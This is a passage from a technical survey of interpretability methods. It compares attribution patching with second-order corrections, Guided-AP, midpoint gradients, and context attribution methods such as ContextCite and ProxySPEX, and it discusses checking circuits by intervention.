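| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

On the names task in Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that a single correction overshot and doubled the error. In every other case, the correction reduced the error, by about 4% to 92%.

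The results on facts are harder to explain. Integrated gradients along a component's own patch should reach the true effect with enough points. On Gemma-2-2B, this method agrees almost perfectly with the five-step correction, but both are about 40% off. On Pythia's names task, integrated gradients was no more accurate with 35 points than with 10. An error that doesn't shrink with more points probably isn't due to curvature along the patch, so the second-order account can't be the whole explanation there.

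To decide which estimates to trust, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

In the example with M(a) = a², R is 1 because the correction is as large as the estimate. On Pythia-410M, flagging every component with R above 0.3 caught 89% of those with errors above 50%. This rule flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged ones had errors above 50%. These figures imply that about 16% of all components had errors that large.

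For the saturated head, the warning can be more useful than the correction. At s = 8, R is about 5, so the method flags the estimate. But the curvature, like the gradient, is nearly zero there, so correcting for it changes the prediction only from −0.003 to −0.020. With five steps, the prediction is −0.950, within 8% of the true value of −0.881.

Correcting the estimate for a flagged component is also slower than patching the component exactly. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per component for the correction, or ten with five steps. An exact patch takes one forward pass and has no approximation error. Computing R for a component takes as much work as correcting its estimate, because R contains the correction term. The simplest response to a suspicious estimate is therefore to patch the component.

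### Learning from a few exact patches

Exact patches can also improve the estimates for components that we haven't patched. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) starts from an example in GPT-2 where four components accounted for 80% of the error on test prompts. The same components had large errors on separate calibration prompts, usually in the same direction. A few exact measurements could therefore remove most of the error and reveal a pattern in the remaining error.

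Their method, Guided-AP, works in two settings. When there is only one prompt, it patches a small sample of components chosen across the whole range of estimated effects, then adds the sample's median error to the estimate for every unpatched component. For instance, if the true effects of four unpatched components exceed their estimates by 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, adding 0.02 to each estimate reduces the total error from 0.08 to 0.02. Guided-AP uses the remaining patches on the components with the largest estimates.

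The median error has to come from a representative sample of components. When the researchers took it from the components with the largest estimates instead, the shift increased the error in eight of nine settings, nearly doubling it on the names task with Gemma-2-9B.

They tested this version on all the neurons in selected layers of Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, using names, facts and subject–verb agreement. With 256 exact patches per layer, 64 of them for the sample, the average error was 11% to 26% lower than when they spent the same computing time on checking the largest estimates. For the names task on Gemma-2-9B, they also compared other methods. Here the error is the sum of all absolute errors divided by the sum of all absolute effects:

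| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.29 |
| Exact patches of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.61 |
| Second-order correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.69 |
| The same correction with five steps | 1.31% | 169.23 |
| Integrated gradients, eight points, 256 neurons | 1.31% | 147.10 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.69 |
| Exact patches of every neuron | 0% | 125.24 |

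The five-step correction of 256 neurons took longer than patching all 14,336 neurons exactly. Plain attribution patching was already quite accurate here, with an error of 1.47%, possibly because patching a single neuron changes much less than patching a whole attention head, so ignoring curvature causes less error. The two papers define relative error differently, so we can't compare their percentages directly.

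Whether the sample saves time depends on the accuracy we want. On the names task, getting the error below 1% took 16.4 seconds per layer when checking only the largest estimates and 2.1 seconds with Guided-AP. On subject–verb agreement, checking 32 neurons was enough and took 0.4 seconds, while Guided-AP took 1.3. On facts, Guided-AP didn't get the error below 1%.

In the other setting, there are many prompts of the same kind, and a separate correction is learned for each component. The tests used the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 1,600 exact measurements on 50 groups of calibration prompts for each model and task. For facts, the learned corrections reduced the error in each head's average effect by 75% to 79% on new prompts, without any further patching. But they increased the error by 52% on the names task with Qwen2.5, and there was no clear gain for subject–verb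 agreement. Calibration oversampled heads with large estimates, which Zhang and colleagues consider a likely cause of the failure. Where the corrections helped, it would take roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts for them to save as much computation as the calibration used.

### Gradients at the midpoint

We can also reduce the error by moving the point where we take the gradient. For a quadratic output, the gradient halfway along the patch gives the exact effect. If h(t) = c + bt + qt², then

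h(1) − h(0) = b + q, h′(0) = b, h′(½) = b + q

The gradient at the start misses q. The slope at the midpoint is too high for one half of the patch and too low for the other, and the two errors cancel. In the example with M(a) = a² and a patch from 1 to 3, the slope at 2 is 4, so the estimate is 4 × 2 = 8, which equals the true effect.

The same argument works in any number of dimensions. When we expand M around the midpoint, the second-order term is ⅛δᵀHδ at both ends, because reversing δ doesn't change it. This term cancels when we subtract one end from the other, so the error starts with the third-order term. But the rule is exact only for quadratics. For the saturated head, whose curve is far from quadratic, the midpoint gradient predicts −0.452, about half the true change.

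In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) used midpoint gradients to predict the effects of patches in fourteen models from six families, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Their 90 tasks covered grammar, sentiment, facts and names. They first patched the final internal state, from which the model computes its next word. Replacing this whole state with the one from another prompt gives exactly that prompt's output, so the true effect is known without approximation. The average midpoint estimate was typically within 0.05% to 3.8% of the true effect, depending on the model.

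Most of their test sets contain every pair of prompts in both directions. Averaging start-point gradients over the two directions then averages the slopes at both ends of the patch, which also cancels the second-order error. For a cubic, h(t) = c + bt + qt² + rt³, the results are:

| Estimate | Value | Error |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | b + q + r | |
| Average slope at the two ends | b + q + 1.5r | +0.5r |
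| Slope at the midpoint | b + q + 0.75r | −0.25r |

The midpoint should therefore have half the error, with the opposite sign. Across thirteen of the models, the signs were opposite in 880 of 882 cases, and the median ratio of the errors was −0.52. They analysed Gemma-2-9B separately because it limits its logits with a curved function, which makes linear estimates less accurate. The midpoint also did worse in some results on test sets without both directions. In one task for each of the Llama models, the start-point estimate was significantly closer.

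Inside the network, the midpoint estimate was more accurate at most of the places tested, but it is no longer faster than an exact patch. Each component has its own midpoint, so we have to run the model forwards with that component moved halfway and then run it backwards, while an exact patch takes only a forward run. Averaging attribution patching over both directions is an alternative that takes little computation, but the cancellation is no longer exact inside the network because the other components also have different values on the two prompts.

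Midpoint gradients are more useful for patching part of a state, because one gradient gives a first-order prediction of the effect of patching any part. Suppose a patch changes a two-number state by (1, 0) and the gradient is (1, 1). Copying the whole state raises the output by 1. Copying only the part of the change along the direction halfway between these two vectors raises the output by 1.207, because the part left out would have lowered it by 0.207.

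This matters for methods that learn which direction to patch. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to make the other prompt's answer as likely as possible, as distributed alignment search, a common method, does. In six small models, patching the learned direction moved the output significantly more than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained directions to match the effect of patching the whole state. So a large effect from patching a learned direction is weak evidence that the model itself uses that direction, unless we compare it with the effect of patching the whole state.

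### Switching off passages of a prompt

When a language model answers a question from several documents, we may want to know which passages led to the answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) address this in *ContextCite* by treating each sentence as a feature. They delete random sets of sentences and compute how probable the original answer is with the shortened prompt. They then fit a linear surrogate to the log-odds of the answer:

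log(p/(1 − p)) ≈ w₀ + w₁m₁ + … + w_d m_d

Here p is the probability of the answer under mask m. Effects are easier to add up in log-odds. If one passage raises the probability from 50% to 90% and another then raises it to 98.8%, the gains are 40 and 8.8 percentage points, but each passage adds 2.2 to the log-odds.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the lasso, as LIME does. It suits long prompts where only a few sentences matter, because fitting a model with mostly zero weights takes far fewer masks than there are features. In their tests, a model fitted with 32 masks predicted the answer's probability under new masks better than the alternatives, including gradient-based scores. They judged the predictions by rank correlation, which measures how well the predictions put the masks in the right order.

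The gradient scores in this comparison are the sizes of the gradients with respect to the numbers that represent the words. A size is never negative, so these scores can't show that a passage counts against the answer. Suppose one passage adds 2 to the log-odds, another subtracts 2, and both have a gradient of size 1:

| Passages left in | Change in log-odds | Sum of gradient sizes | Linear fit to masks |
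|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Supporting only | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Misleading only | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient sizes have zero correlation with the actual changes, while the linear fit predicts them perfectly. Keeping the gradient's sign would help, but we would also have to multiply it by the distance to an off value. A deleted sentence has no off value, and deleting it moves all the later words to new positions. Like other deletion tests, this one would favour masks even with signed gradients, so it doesn't show which method better predicts the effect of rewording a passage.

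A linear surrogate still misses interactions, such as two passages that together contain the answer but are useless separately. SPEX finds interactions among many features by choosing its masks in patterns borrowed from error-correcting codes, which let it work out a few large Fourier coefficients from their combined effect on the output. It can need tens of thousands of model runs, and ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many. ProxySPEX fits a set of small decision trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and reads the interactions off the trees. The trees find large interactions efficiently because the features in a large interaction usually also have effects on their own or in smaller groups.

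The linear fit that ProxySPEX beat on held-out masks, described earlier, was also based on masks, so that result isn't evidence about gradients. A gradient has no terms for interactions. Second derivatives could add them for pairs of words, but they describe small changes, while a deletion removes whole words and may involve more than two.

### Checking circuits by intervention

Interactions also limit what we can conclude about a circuit from patching its components one at a time. If the output is the product of two activations, setting both to zero lowers it no more than setting either one to zero, as in the earlier example where both features are needed. In Zhang and Wang's expansion, the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects by a cross term, δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, which neither attribution patching nor their correction includes.

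A circuit therefore needs a joint test, such as leaving its edges intact, patching all the others, and checking whether the model still gives the same output. As with ablation, the result can depend on the replacement values. Good estimates of separate effects don't guarantee that a circuit will pass, and a method can be better at estimating separate effects than at finding circuits, or the reverse. GIM, a method meant for finding circuits that changes how gradients pass through the softmax, estimated separate effects significantly worse than plain attribution patching in 12 of Zhang and Wang's 13 comparisons.

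Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use gradients on a larger scale in *Circuit Tracing*. They replace some of a model's layers with a stand-in made of more interpretable features, and hold the attention weights and normalisation fixed at their values for the prompt. The direct effect of one feature on another is then linear, so gradients give it exactly. The result is a graph of which features influence which.

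The graph is exact only for the stand-in model, so the researchers check it in the original model. If the graph shows that a group of features leads to a certain word, they suppress that group and run the model again. The features further along the path should weaken, and the word should become less likely. This tests the stand-in and the linear approximation together, so a wrong prediction can come from a failure in either.

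Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph can't explain why a head attended to one word rather than another. Tanyel and Ayvaz's results give some idea of how much this leaves out. When they held attention fixed in the six small models, whole-state patches kept 90% of their summed effect, while learned directions lost 39% of their effect. A graph with fixed attention may therefore account for most of the effect of an ordinary patch in models of this size but miss much of the effect of an intervention trained to change the output.
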